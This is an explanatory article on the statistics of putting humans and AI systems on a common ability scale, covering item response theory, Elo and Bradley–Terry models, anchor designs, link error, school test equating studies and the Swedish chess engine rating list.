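# Comparing human and AI performance when they share no common tests or opponents

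## What a common scale requires

A claim that an AI system performs above human level puts people and machines on one scale. The scale is easy to establish when a person and a program answer the same exam questions or play each other. Very often they have done neither, and someone compares scores from two different tests, or ratings earned against two different sets of opponents. The theory of such comparisons is older than AI. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, developed it for school examinations and intelligence tests, and statisticians developed a closely related theory for sports leagues and taste tests.

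Chess provides an example. Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion and still the top-ranked player, had a rating of 2804 in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), a report on the international chess federation's list. Stockfish, a free chess program, had a rating of 3652 in April 2026 on a list from a group that plays chess programs against one another, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026). Both figures are Elo ratings, which estimate playing strength from results. If both players had earned their ratings in one set of games, the 848-point difference would mean that Stockfish could be expected to score about 99.2% of the points against Carlsen.

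Carlsen earned his 2804 rating against people, and Stockfish earned its 3652 against other engines. A rating pool is a set of players whose ratings come from games against each other, and these are two separate pools. Nobody seriously doubts that Stockfish is the stronger player, but the two lists can't establish whether the gap is 848 points, 500 or 1,500. In less lopsided cases, it is also unclear which player is stronger.

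### One curve for tests and games

Suppose a test-taker has an ability θ, and an item (one question or task) has a difficulty b, both on the same scale. The simplest model in item response theory (IRT), the branch of statistics that estimates abilities and difficulties together, gives the probability of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. Georg Rasch published the model in 1960. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) places it in a series of attempts that includes Thurstone's 1925 work, which put intelligence tests written for children of particular ages on one continuous scale.

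An analyst cannot observe the abilities θ or the difficulties b directly, so they estimate both from a table of right and wrong answers by finding the values that make the table most probable. The likelihood is the probability of the table as a function of those values.

A common extension gives each item a second number, its discrimination a, for how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones:

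P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Evaluators of language models now use both versions. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on what AI evaluations measure, that two language models with the same share of right answers can receive different ability estimates if their mistakes fall on items with different discriminations. "Ability" here is a parameter of an assumed statistical model, and its value can change if the analyst assumes a different one.

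The Elo formula gives the expected score of player A against player B, with a draw counting as half a point:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The Elo formula is the one-parameter curve with an opponent in place of the test item. A hard question corresponds to a strong opponent, and a wrong answer counts as a loss. Only the unit differs, with one logit equal to about 174 Elo points. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, in which each player i has a positive strength γi and beats player j with probability γi/(γi + γj). *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) traces the model to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of γ, plus a constant chosen by whoever runs the list.

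### Why separate data leave the gap open

That free constant is harmless inside one pool. Between two pools it is the whole problem, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Let a group of people answer one set of questions and a group of AI systems answer another, with no question and no test-taker in common. The likelihood is a product with one factor for each answer, and each factor depends only on the difference θ − b for one test-taker and one item. Now pick any number c. Add it to the ability of every AI system and to the difficulty of every question that the AI systems answered. For each of their answers,

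(θ + c) − (b + c) = θ − b

so the factor stays as it was. The people's factors contain none of the altered numbers. The likelihood of all the data together is therefore the same for every c. If one value of c puts the AI systems above the people, a sufficiently negative value puts them below, and the fit is exactly as good.

Suppose people answer 50% of their questions correctly and an AI system answers 88% of its own correctly. One solution gives the people ability 0, the AI system ability 2, and every question difficulty 0. Another keeps the people's values but gives the AI system ability −1 and its questions difficulty −3, so the AI system is weaker than the people but took a much easier test. Both solutions predict 50% and 88%. A million more answers of the same kind would make the two percentages more precise but wouldn't help us choose between the solutions.

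Software will usually report a gap between humans and AI even when they share no tests or opponents. If the program centres the difficulties of each test on zero, the user has assumed that the tests are equally hard. If it uses a Bayesian prior that pulls both groups toward the same average ability, the gap comes largely from that prior. The standard errors may look reasonable in either case, so it makes sense to check where the constant linking the two scales came from before looking at them.

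The two-parameter model also leaves the unit of the scale undetermined. Replacing every θ in one data set with kθ + c, every b with kb + c and every a with a/k, for any positive k, leaves the product a(θ − b) unchanged. Neither levels nor distances can then be compared across groups, so one cannot conclude that the best AI system leads the average one by more than the best student leads the average student. The Rasch model and the Elo formula fix the unit only by assuming that the curve is equally steep everywhere, so that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one among engines as well as among people.

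### Connected games and unbeaten players

Game results can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each player and a line between any two who have met. If the points fall into separate clusters, each cluster has its own free constant, and there is "no basis for rating" a member of one cluster against a member of another, as Hunter paraphrases Lester Ford's 1957 analysis. If the lines connect every player to every other, directly or through other players, everyone shares a single constant, which cancels out of the difference between any two ratings. Two players who have never met can therefore be compared through a chain of intermediate opponents.

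Even when games connect all the players, the estimates of their strength may not be finite. Suppose two groups have met often and group A has won every game between them. Doubling the strength of everyone in A makes these results more probable, and so does each further doubling, so the likelihood never reaches a maximum. Ford's condition excludes this case by requiring that, however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each game, there must be a path along the arrows from every player to every other.

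Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, sort pairs of players by these paths. If paths run in both directions, the estimated chance of a win is strictly between 0 and 1. If a path runs in only one direction, the estimate is exactly 1 for the player at its start. If there is no path, every value from 0 to 1 fits equally well. The two chess lists alone give no path between Stockfish and Carlsen. If the two played a match and Stockfish won every game, its estimated chance of beating Carlsen would be 1, which is an infinite gap on the Elo scale.

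A clean sweep implies an infinite Elo gap, which isn't believable, so the result should be read as a lower bound. If an engine wins n games out of n, the usual 95% standard rules out any true winning chance p for which p to the power n is below 0.05. Ten straight wins therefore put the engine at least 183 Elo points ahead, and a hundred put it at least 607 ahead. About 400 straight wins would be needed to support the nominal 848 as a minimum, and no number of wins can establish a maximum.

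If an analyst counts a draw as half a win and half a loss, a single draw provides results in both directions and makes the estimate finite. Butler and Whelan note that counting draws this way violates the model's assumptions about the data but can work well in practice for estimating strengths. The estimated gap would still depend on a single half point.

Tests have the same problem at the top. An AI system that answers every question correctly has no finite ability estimate under the Rasch model. The test does not measure how far the system's ability exceeds the difficulty of the questions.

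### What can serve as an anchor

An anchor is something two data sets share that fixes one scale relative to the other. *Equating and linking tests*, a guide for users of the Rasch-model program Winsteps, lists four kinds: common items, common persons, groups with the same spread of ability, and items of similar content. Each gives the missing constant only if some assumption holds, and some of these assumptions are much more believable than others when comparing people with machines.

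The usual way to link the two groups is through common items, which are questions that both people and AI systems answer alongside others that only one side sees. This assumes that the shared questions are equally hard for people and AI systems of the same overall ability. When an item is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability, psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF). DIF in the shared questions could badly distort the comparison. For example, if they were all long multiplications, the scale would place a pocket calculator above most mathematicians.

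A standard check is to estimate the difficulties of the shared items separately in each group and plot one set against the other. The points should lie along a straight line, and the analyst removes items far from it from the link. The Winsteps documentation suggests a practical minimum of five shared items, spread from easy to hard. It also warns that if the outlying items fall mostly on one side of the line, dropping the worst of them trims that side and biases the link.

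A common-person link relies on test-takers who sit both tests, or players who compete in both pools. The link is good if they bring the same ability to both. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter on connecting American school tests, lists the usual reasons they may not: fatigue on the second test, hints picked up from the first, and a long delay between the two. For a program, the concerns are instead a changed version, faster hardware or a different time allowance per move. If the scale's unit is not already fixed, setting both the shift and the unit requires at least two common test-takers of different ability.

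The equivalent-groups design links two tests without shared questions or test takers. A testing agency randomly splits a large group of test takers in half, gives each half a different test, and attributes any difference in average score to the tests. This design is useless for comparing people with machines because it assumes that both groups have the same distribution of ability, which is what the comparison is meant to test.

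If people and AI systems each receive a random draw from the same bank of questions, the two sets are equally hard on average, so the comparison can be sound even if the sets share no questions. The two draws can still differ in difficulty by chance. If question difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits and each side gets 50 questions, the difference in average difficulty has a standard error of 0.3 logits, or about 52 Elo points.

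The weakest anchor is a judgment that certain items resemble each other. The Winsteps documentation calls this "virtual equating" and describes a manual method in which the judge prints both lists of items in order of difficulty, lays the sheets side by side, and slides one up or down until the combined order makes sense. The result depends on the judge's sense of which items are equally hard, and people have little practice judging that for machines.

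Whichever anchor is in use, the arithmetic is similar. Let m_A and s_A be the mean and standard deviation of the shared items' difficulties (or the shared persons' abilities) as estimated on scale A, and m_B and s_B the same for scale B. A value x on scale B becomes

m_A + (s_A / s_B)(x − m_B)

on scale A. The ratio sets the unit and the rest sets the shift. If the ratio is close to 1, most analysts leave the unit alone and apply only the shift.

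### Four strengths of link

Linking is the general term for expressing scores from one test or pool on the scale of another. How trustworthy the result is depends on how similar the tests and the test-takers were, and the National Research Council distinguishes four cases.

Equating applies only to forms of one test that follow the same blueprint, have about the same difficulty and reliability, and are given under the same conditions for the same purpose. Linear equating matches the mean and standard deviation of scores on the two forms. Equipercentile equating matches the whole distribution, so the score at the 80th percentile of one form corresponds to the score at the 80th percentile of the other. After equating, it should not matter to a candidate which form they take. The forms need similar reliability because otherwise a weak candidate would choose the less reliable one, where luck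 affects scores more.

Calibration covers tests that share a framework but differ in length or specification, such as a short screening version of a long exam, or tests for successive school grades. Analysts commonly use item response theory (IRT) for this. Once they have placed a large bank of items on one scale, any selection from the bank gives results on that scale.

Projection uses a regression to predict scores on one test from scores on another, based on a sample of people who took both. The tests need not measure the same thing. The prediction works in only one direction. When Virginia changed its school tests in 1997, the old and new 8th-grade mathematics tests had a correlation of 0.81. A pupil two standard deviations above average on the old test would have a predicted score 1.62 standard deviations above average on the new one, and projecting that score back gives 1.31 rather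 than the original 2.

When different groups take different tests, moderation is the only way left to put their scores on a common scale. An analyst either matches the two distributions of scores (statistical moderation) or asks judges which performances correspond (social moderation). The National Research Council considers the results good only for very general comparisons. Statistical moderation can give absurd results when comparing people and machines, because matching distributions assumes that the groups are alike. Applied to the two chess lists, it would treat the median engine as equal to the median rated human.

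A comparison of people and AI systems on different questions can qualify as calibration if it has a sound anchor. To qualify as equating, it also needs questions that come from the same blueprint and are answered under the same conditions. Conditions are rarely the same when people have a time limit and AI systems have a computing budget.

### The error in the link

A conversion between two tests or two rating pools is an estimate, unlike the exact conversion from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The uncertainty in that estimate, called the link error, adds to the uncertainty in each score.

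Take the simplest possible link. One player from each pool meet for 100 games, all of them decisive, and one player wins 60. Turning the Elo formula around,

gap = 400 × log10(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 70 points

The winning share of 0.60 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), which is 0.049. Near that score, a change of 0.01 in the share moves the gap by about 7.2 points, so the standard error of the gap is about 35. For n decisive games and a winning share p, the general formula is

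standard error ≈ 173.7 / √(n p (1 − p))

The range within two standard errors of 70 runs from about zero to about 140, so a hundred games barely establish who is better. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 5,000 games at the same score.

The formula also implies that matches between near-equals make the best links, because their games carry the most information. If the true gap were 848 points, 100 games would give a nominal standard error of about 200 points, and matching the precision of the 60–40 contest would take some 3,200 games. Draws improve precision a little. A player with 40 wins, 40 draws and 20 losses also scores 60%, but the standard error is about 27 points.

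Now carry other ratings across. Let player A have rating r_A in one pool and player B rating r_B in the other, and let c be the constant that converts the first scale to the second. The gap is r_A + c − r_B. If the three errors are independent, their variances add:

(standard error of the gap)² = (s_A)² + (s_B)² + (s_link)²

Here s_link should include whatever uncertainty the two linking players have within their own pools, since c depends on their ratings too.

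Ratings within an engine list are very precise. In *CEGT*, for example, Stockfish 18 is rated 3612, plus or minus 11, after 2,800 games (Schüle, 2026). If the 11 is a 95% margin, s_A is about 5.6. If the human rating has a standard error of 15 and the 100-game link has one of 35, the gap has a standard error of about 39 points, and the link accounts for more than four-fifths of the variance. A million more games against other engines would barely reduce the gap's standard error.

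Comparing fifty engines with fifty people does not help either, because every comparison uses the same c, so an error in c shifts them all together and does not average out. The narrow margins on a rating list apply to positions within the list, not to the list's overall level. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 ± 9 on a list for one chess variant with shuffled starting positions and 3829 ± 5 on a list for another.

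The same reasoning holds for tests that share items. Wright and Stone (1999), in *Connecting Tests*, estimate the linking constant as the average difference between the shared items' difficulties on the two tests. With N people per test and K shared items, its standard error is about 3.5/√(NK) logits. Each difficulty estimate has an error of about 2.5/√N, and taking the difference between two estimates multiplies this by √2, which gives the 3.5. For 200 people per test and 10 shared items, the standard error is 0.08 logits, or 14 Elo points. This is much smaller than the chess match's standard error because it is based on 4,000 answers.

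The variances of the errors along a chain also add, so four successive links with standard errors of 35 points each have a joint standard error of about 70. Wright and Stone recommend closing chains into loops where possible. If tests A, B and C each share items with the other two, the shifts from A to B, B to C and C back to A should sum to zero within a few standard errors. A sum far from zero indicates a bad link, which the standard error of any single link would not reveal.

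These formulas cover only sampling error. If the anchor's assumption is false, for example because the shared questions suit machines better than people, the link has a bias that more data will not reduce and that the standard error does not include.

### What "human level" can mean

A sound link places an AI system on the human scale. Any comparison with humans still depends on which point on that scale represents "human", and writers use at least four different points.

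"Above the average person" compares the system with the mean or median of a stated population, such as the adults of one country. On specialist questions, that average can be close to what guessing would score. The average test-taker also differs from the average person. People with a tournament chess rating have chosen to play tournament chess, so a player with the median rating would easily beat most adults.

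"Above experts" normally means above the average of a group with some qualification, so up to half of the group may still be better than the system. Readers easily take the phrase to mean "better than any expert". The result also depends on how an expert is defined, since a doctoral student and a professor with thirty years' experience may both qualify.

To be "above the best person", a system must exceed the highest ability in the population. The natural stand-in for that ability is the top score in a sample, which is partly luck. If 100 people all have a true success rate of 70% and each answers 50 questions, the top score will be about 85% on average. A system with a true rate of 80% would usually score below that, despite being better than every person in the sample. In a small sample, the top score can also be too low, because the sample may miss the most exceptional people.

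"Above a committee" has no clear meaning until someone states how the committee decides. If five experts each have a 70% chance of being right on every question and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 84% of the time, a gain of about 137 Elo points over one member. If the committee instead gets credit whenever at least one member is right, it scores 99.8%, a gain of about 900 points, which is more than the nominal gap between Stockfish and Carlsen. That second score hardly counts as human performance, because nobody on the committee knows which member to believe. Real experts also share training and therefore mistakes, so an actual vote would gain less than the calculation suggests.

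On a single scale, a system above the best person is also above the average expert and the average adult. Whether it is above a committee depends on the members and the rule for combining their judgments, and a vote among novices may well score below one strong individual. Link error limits how finely a system can be placed among these levels. If the average expert and the best expert are 100 Elo points apart, a link with a standard error of 35 has a 95% interval about 140 points wide, which can include both. The human data also have to match the claim. A random sample of a hundred adults gives a reasonable estimate of the average adult but almost no information about the best person alive.

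## School tests with different questions and different pupils

In the early 1970s, the US Congress wanted to know whether Title I, the main federal programme for schools in poor areas, was improving children's reading. Schools used whichever commercial reading test they had bought, so nobody could compare gains between districts. At Congress's request, the US Office of Education paid the Educational Testing Service about $1 million to put eight reading tests on one scale. These eight made up almost 90% of the reading tests states were using.

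The resulting Anchor Test Study relied on common test-takers. A norming phase with about 200,000 pupils established how children across the country scored. In the equating phase, pupils in 21 groups of about 5,000 took two tests each, and the researchers used the pairs of scores to convert every test to the scale of the Metropolitan Achievement Test. *Anchor Test Study* (Bianchini and Loret, 1974) provides the conversion tables for grades 4 to 6, which came out of a 34-volume report.

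According to the National Research Council, scores could be converted with reasonable accuracy between tests with similar content. The conversions were about the same for boys and girls but differed between racial groups. The conversion tables covered test editions from 1964 to 1971 and were obsolete on release, mainly because publishers had changed the tests. Each new test needed a new study. Even unchanged tests need relinking from time to time, because a school that teaches towards one test makes that test easier for its pupils without making the other tests easier.

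### The verdict on linking unlike tests

In 1997, President Clinton proposed national tests in reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested that statistical links between existing tests could serve the same purpose, and Congress asked the National Research Council whether this was feasible. In 1999, the Council's committee concluded that it was not feasible to put the full range of state and commercial tests on a single scale, or to convert individual pupils' scores to the scale of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of pupils' knowledge. It found that linking fewer tests would help little unless they were very similar in content, format, margin of error and use. The committee accepted that links could be calculated. A formula could even convert reading scores to mathematics scores, but the results would have no clear meaning.

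A link between North Carolina's mathematics test and NAEP was among the better attempts. Researchers gave 2,824 pupils in 99 schools a version of the state test that included two blocks of NAEP questions. Their conversion predicted the state's average NAEP score with only modest error. But the National Research Council reports that they had to shift it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. A shift of 0.2 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, so two pupils with the same state score could have noticeably different predicted NAEP scores. The link also became less accurate as North Carolina's scores rose somewhat more on the state test than on NAEP, probably because teaching had moved towards the state test.

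Such links are very imprecise for individual pupils. A 1998 study of four states matched pupils' state scores with their NAEP results and found that the 95% interval for one pupil's converted score was almost two standard deviations wide.

A link can also be precise but misleading. In 1992, 8,239 applicants to the US armed forces took both the military's entrance test and a NAEP survey, and the link between the two reproduced the distribution of scores to within about 0.02 standard deviations. But the applicants knew the NAEP survey did not count, so they may not have tried very hard on it. If so, the link understates what they knew.

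### What the anchor design never observes

Testing agencies often give different groups of pupils different test forms that share some questions, called anchor questions. They rarely make pupils sit two full tests. For example, one group might take form X in spring and another might take form Y in autumn, with both groups answering the same anchor questions.

| | Form X | Anchor | Form Y |
|---|---|---|---|
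| Spring pupils | observed | observed | never observed |
| Autumn pupils | never observed | observed | observed |

To compare the forms, the analyst needs to know how one population would have done on both, which means filling in the two empty cells. A common method first sorts the spring pupils by anchor score. Suppose half score low on the anchor and average 20 marks on form X, while the other half score high and average 30, so the spring average is 25. The autumn pupils are stronger, with 20% scoring low on the anchor and 80% scoring high, so the analyst predicts that they would have averaged 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 28 marks on form X. If they averaged 24 on form Y, the analyst concludes that form Y is 4 marks harder for them.

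No autumn pupil ever sat form X, so the 28 depends on an assumption. For every anchor score a and every mark x,

Pr(X ≤ x | A = a, spring) = Pr(X ≤ x | A = a, autumn)

and the same must hold for form Y. In words, two pupils with equal anchor scores have the same chances on the rest of the test whichever group they belong to. San Martín and González (2022), in *A Critical View on the NEAT Equating Design*, point out that this condition is "not empirically refutable", because checking it would require the scores that the design leaves out.

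They also work out what can be concluded from the data without the assumption. Suppose half of all pupils took form X and 60% of those scored 20 or less. The share for all pupils then lies between 30%, if none of the other half would have scored that low, and 80%, if all of them would have. This interval is as wide as the share of pupils who did not take the form, so enlarging the spring group narrows the interval for form X and widens it for form Y. In a textbook data set with 1,655 pupils on one form and 1,638 on the other, each interval covers about half of the possible range. Sorting pupils by anchor score cannot narrow both intervals at once.

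These bounds are deliberately extreme, since nobody expects every autumn pupil to fail a test much like the one they passed. The assumption is often reasonable when both groups have followed the same curriculum. But the bounds show that the final conversion comes mostly from the assumption rather than the scores.

Other methods make different assumptions. Chained equating uses the spring pupils to convert form X scores to anchor scores, and the autumn pupils to convert anchor scores to form Y scores. It assumes that each conversion would be the same in the other group. IRT assumes that all the questions measure one ability and that the anchor questions keep their relative difficulties in both groups. Research in *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking* (von Davier and Liu, 2006) describes such assumptions as nontestable. *Testing the Untestable Assumptions of the Chain and Poststratification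 Equating Methods* (Holland, von Davier and colleagues, 2006) notes that this makes it difficult to say whether chaining or sorting by anchor score is more correct.

Sometimes we have a specific reason to doubt the assumption. In Chile's former university entrance test, science candidates chose a physics, chemistry or biology form, and each form shared 54 of its 80 questions with the others. A candidate who chose chemistry had probably studied more chemistry than a physics candidate with the same score on the shared questions. San Martín and González therefore assumed only that candidates tend to do better on the form they chose. This assumption is also untestable, but it is easier to believe. It narrowed the bounds on the conversion between forms but still left more than one possible conversion.

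### How large the errors are with a real anchor

Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, measured equating errors on real examinations. They took 1,000 high-stakes papers from two Cambridge examination boards, each with at least 5,000 candidates, and split each paper into two shorter forms that shared some questions. They tested 69 equating methods using only one form's answers from each of two groups of candidates. Because every candidate had sat the whole paper, Benton and Carroll could compare each method's score conversion with one based on everybody's scores on both forms.

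They created 60 scenarios by varying the number of candidates, the share of questions in common (18% to 40%) and the difference in ability between the groups. The table gives the best method's average error, as a percentage of the available marks, when the forms shared 25% of their marks.

| Candidates per form | Random groups | Groups about 0.4 SD apart | Groups about 0.8 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|
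| 50 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Having forty times as many candidates cut the error to about a fifth with random groups, but only halved it with groups 0.8 standard deviations apart. Plain frequency estimation, a less suitable method that sorts candidates by anchor score as in the example above, did much worse. Its median error was 6.5% with 2,000 candidates per form, an 18% overlap and the largest group difference. With random groups, its error was 0.5%.

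When the groups differed in ability, much of the error was bias. Many older methods underestimated the difficulty of the form the stronger group took. An anchor score depends partly on luck, so matching candidates on it corrects for only part of the difference between the groups. Methods that allow for measurement error in the anchor and methods based on IRT had less of this bias.

Benton and Carroll found that 47 of the 69 methods each had an alternative that did better in all 60 scenarios. With 100 candidates or fewer, the best choices were usually odds-transform equating, a simple new formula of their own, or an extension of the Rasch model to questions worth several marks. With 500 or more candidates and unequal groups, IRT models that let questions differ in discrimination did best. The leading methods were often within 0.1 percentage points of each other, so the choice among them mattered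 less than how similar the groups were.

Conditions in this study favored the methods. Both forms came from the same paper, and the groups had prepared for the same examination. The errors would probably be larger if the groups were much further apart or the tests were less alike, and both are often true in comparisons between people and AI systems.

### Linking without an anchor

Some large testing programmes have had to do without common questions. *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating* (2024) cites Italy's national school tests and earlier versions of Sweden's university admission test, both taken by groups that were not equivalent.

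One substitute for an anchor is to match pupils on background variables such as school grades, type of school or scores on another test. The calculation is the same, with a pupil's background in place of the anchor score. The analyst must assume that, on either form, pupils with the same background would have the same distribution of scores whichever group they came from. This assumption fails if the background information means different things in the two groups, for example because one region's teachers grade more strictly.

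Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková (2026), in *Sequential generalized kernel equating*, study a case in which one of the background variables is a test with several forms. In their simulations, first putting that test's forms on one scale reduced the bias in the main link, especially when the two groups scored differently on the background test and it correlated strongly with the main test. This first step needs its own justification, because simply matching the two groups' distributions on the background test removes any real difference in ability on it along with the difference in difficulty. The approach is also of little use for comparing people with AI systems, since a language model has no school type or teacher's grades to match on.

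A cruder approach is to match the two score distributions directly, on the assumption that the same kind of pupils took both tests. The National Research Council collected several checks on such links:

- Ercikan (1997) matched state test results to NAEP in four states and found that the link varied from state to state, with effects of 0.18 to 0.6 standard deviations.
- Linn and Kiplinger (1995) made conversion tables from 1990 data and applied them to 1992 scores. State averages were off by at most 0.15 standard deviations, but the error near the bottom of the scale was about 0.3.
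- A federal study converted NAEP results to the scale of an international mathematics and science survey. In Minnesota, whose pupils took both, the predicted shares in the international top tenth and top half were within 2 to 5 percent of the actual ones.

The method can therefore work for the average of a large population when both tests sample that population.

Experts can also link two tests by judging how hard the questions are, or by reading written descriptions of "basic" or "advanced" performance and deciding which score on each test corresponds to them. Waltman (1997) compared the thresholds that judges set for the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills with the official NAEP levels, which are based on the same descriptions. The judges set lower thresholds on the Iowa tests, so more pupils reached each level there than NAEP suggested. Among pupils who took both tests, agreement was particularly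 poor at the advanced level, where two-thirds or more were classified differently. Linking the tests statistically did not solve the problem, which suggests that they measured somewhat different things.

Alternatively, experts can compare candidates' scripts. A judge reads one script from each examination and decides which shows the better command of the subject. After many decisions, the analyst can fit the Bradley–Terry model with scripts in place of players. This method relies on judges allowing for the difficulty of the questions. If they tend to overrate a complete answer to an easy question, the link will favour candidates who took the easier paper.

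### Creating the missing anchor

In 2016, the economists Patel and Sandefur linked tests that had shared no questions or pupils, so that they could compare primary school pupils in rich and poor countries (*A Rosetta Stone for Human Capital*, 2020). Many rich countries take part in TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, and PIRLS, its counterpart for reading. West African and Latin American countries mostly take regional tests, PASEC and LLECE respectively. Patel and Sandefur combined published questions from all four tests and gave them to 2,314 pupils in grades 4 to 8 at 51 schools in the Indian state of Bihar. Each pupil took one of six booklets of about 57 questions, translated into Hindi.

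The researchers scored each pupil's answers once for every test, using the question difficulties that the test's makers had originally estimated. This gave, for example, a TIMSS score and a PASEC score in mathematics for the same child on the same day. They plotted one score against the other, fitted a smooth curve, and used it to convert the scores of pupils who had taken only one test. This put 628,601 pupils from 80 countries on common scales.

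The new scale changed the estimates for the poorest countries. In Chad, 17% of fourth-grade pupils reached the low international benchmark in mathematics and 5% in reading, while the World Bank's figure, from an earlier linking method, was 44%. The ranking of countries hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the new and old orders in both subjects. Two linking methods can therefore produce similar rankings but very different estimates of how many people pass a fixed threshold. A claim that an AI system has reached human level also depends on a fixed threshold.

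Patel and Sandefur acknowledge weaknesses in their link. Only four mathematics and four reading questions came from the Latin American test, although other researchers recommend at least 30 common questions. The combined test was too hard for most pupils, who on average correctly answered 39% of the questions they attempted, or 10% if blanks count as wrong. Few pupils in Bihar scored highly, so the conversion is least certain for high scores. When the researchers repeatedly left out about a quarter of the questions at random, a typical pupil's score had a standard deviation of about 20 points across the repetitions, compared with 100 points across pupils.

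The curves may also look more precise than they are. Both of a pupil's scores in a subject draw on the same full set of answers, so a lucky guess can raise both. Scores from two separate tests would probably agree less closely. The method also assumes that questions keep their relative difficulty across countries and languages. Patel and Sandefur lacked the original answers for some tests, so they could check this only by comparing the Bihar pupils' results with the published curves by eye. Most questions seemed suitable, though some were unexpectedly easy or hard.

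The Center for Global Development, which published the study, later described a larger project by UNESCO's statistics institute and the organisation behind TIMSS and PIRLS. The two bodies planned to give TIMSS and PIRLS in full to pupils who also sat the regional tests, which would avoid the shortage of common questions.

### Whether one link holds for everyone

A proper link should give the same conversion in every subgroup of test-takers, a property psychometricians call population invariance. If a score of 30 on test X corresponds to 50 on test Y for girls, it should also correspond to 50 for boys. Researchers can check this directly wherever members of each subgroup have taken both tests, which they can't do for the assumption behind the anchor design.

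Research in von Davier and Liu uses a measure that Dorans and Holland introduced in 2000. Let e(x) be the score on Y that corresponds to x in the whole population, e_j(x) the score that corresponds to it in subgroup j, w_j the weight of that subgroup, and σ_Y the standard deviation of scores on Y. Then

RMSD(x) = √( Σ w_j (e_j(x) − e(x))² ) / σ_Y

Suppose Y has a standard deviation of 10, and a score of 30 on X corresponds to 50 on Y for the whole population, but to 49 for one half and 51 for the other. The RMSD at that score is 0.1. Each group's score differs from the overall one by a full point, and one common rule treats differences of more than half a reported point as large enough to matter.

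Links between school tests have often failed this check. The North Carolina link differed between ethnic groups, Linn and Kiplinger's differed between boys and girls, and the conversions in the 1998 four-state study varied by minority status and school district. These children were all of similar age and in the same country, and many had the same teachers and textbooks.

For people and AI systems, invariance would require that a link estimated from people alone match one estimated from AI systems alone. Researchers could estimate the first link with a study like Patel and Sandefur's, giving a few thousand people questions from both a human examination and an AI benchmark to learn which scores correspond. If they used this conversion for an AI system that had taken only the benchmark, they would be assuming that the same scores correspond for machines. To check this, they would have to give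 AI systems both tests. The link would then be unnecessary for those systems, because they would have answered the same questions as people. It would still be useful for later systems that took only one of the tests, as long as they resembled the ones in the check.

The result of such a check depends on how the two groups are weighted. Suppose that the links for people and for AI systems differ by a full standard deviation, and that the data contain 99 people for every AI system. The overall link is the weighted average of the two. If each group is weighted by its size, the RMSD is only about 0.1, but with equal weights it is 0.5. Weighting by size gives the smaller figure because people get 99% of the weight and their link is nearly identical to the overall one.

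Researchers who have both sets of scores only for AI systems can at least estimate the link between the scores separately for each developer's models. Large differences between developers would be a strong reason not to apply a single conversion to all AI systems. Close agreement would be weaker evidence that the conversion also holds for people, because the models may share training data and methods that people do not.

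## Chess engine lists and human ratings

In the 1980s and 1990s, chess programs (engines) still played people in ordinary tournaments and lost a good share of their games. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF, from its Swedish initials) used these games to put a list of engines on the human rating scale.

### The Swedish list and its corrections

The SSDF has rated engines since 1984, mostly by playing them against each other. According to an SSDF explanation copied into a forum post (Laight, 1999, *Chess Tiger*), the association set the level of the whole list by adding several hundred tournament games between computers and people.

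Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* records six corrections to the list's overall level between 1985 and 1989. All six lowered it, by 3 to 70 points each and about 180 points in total. If the errors had come from chance alone, we would expect some corrections to have raised it.

The SSDF did not adjust the overall level of its ratings after the summer of 1991. That level was based on 337 tournament games that engines had played against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. The link-error formula gives a standard error of about 19 points for 337 decisive games with a fairly even score, so by that measure the link was good. The association said it firmly believed that an engine that played enough Swedes would end up close to its listed rating. In December 1999, an engine called Chess Tiger was listed at 2696, and only 11 people in the world had a higher rating.

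Eight months later, the SSDF lowered every rating by 100 points. Its chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, explained in a statement quoted in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003) that the best engines on the latest hardware were not scoring as well against people as the list implied. The SSDF had been unable to arrange its own games against people for years, so it used someone else's collection of recent games between computers and rated humans. According to Sonas, the correction was based on about 100 games from 1997 to 2000, against people with an average rating below 2400. A hundred games give a standard error of up to 35 points, so the right correction could easily have been 50 points or 150. The SSDF also had to guess how much the hardware in those games differed from its own.

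Karlsson offered three possible reasons for the error and said that the association could not tell them apart:

- Swedish ratings might differ from international ones.
- People might have learned to beat computers. The SSDF had already thrown out some older games for this reason. An engine sold in 1988 plays the same chess ten years later, but its human rating falls as opponents discover its weaknesses.
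- A list made from games between computers might spread the ratings out too much.

He also wrote that how well an individual engine's listed rating matches the rating it would earn against people "will most likely never be established", because nobody would play enough games.

### Why engine gaps may shrink against people

If one engine searches 17 moves deep and another 15, the first finds everything the second finds and more, so it wins most of their games. A human opponent does not look nearly that far ahead, so the extra two moves matter less. Sonas estimated that engines were gaining about 70 points a year on the Swedish list, 40 from hardware and 30 from software, and that the gain against people was smaller. Part of the software gain came from opening books, the stored first moves an engine plays without calculating. Programmers could buy older engines and play thousands of games against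 them to find weaknesses in their books, but exploiting those weaknesses does little to improve results against people.

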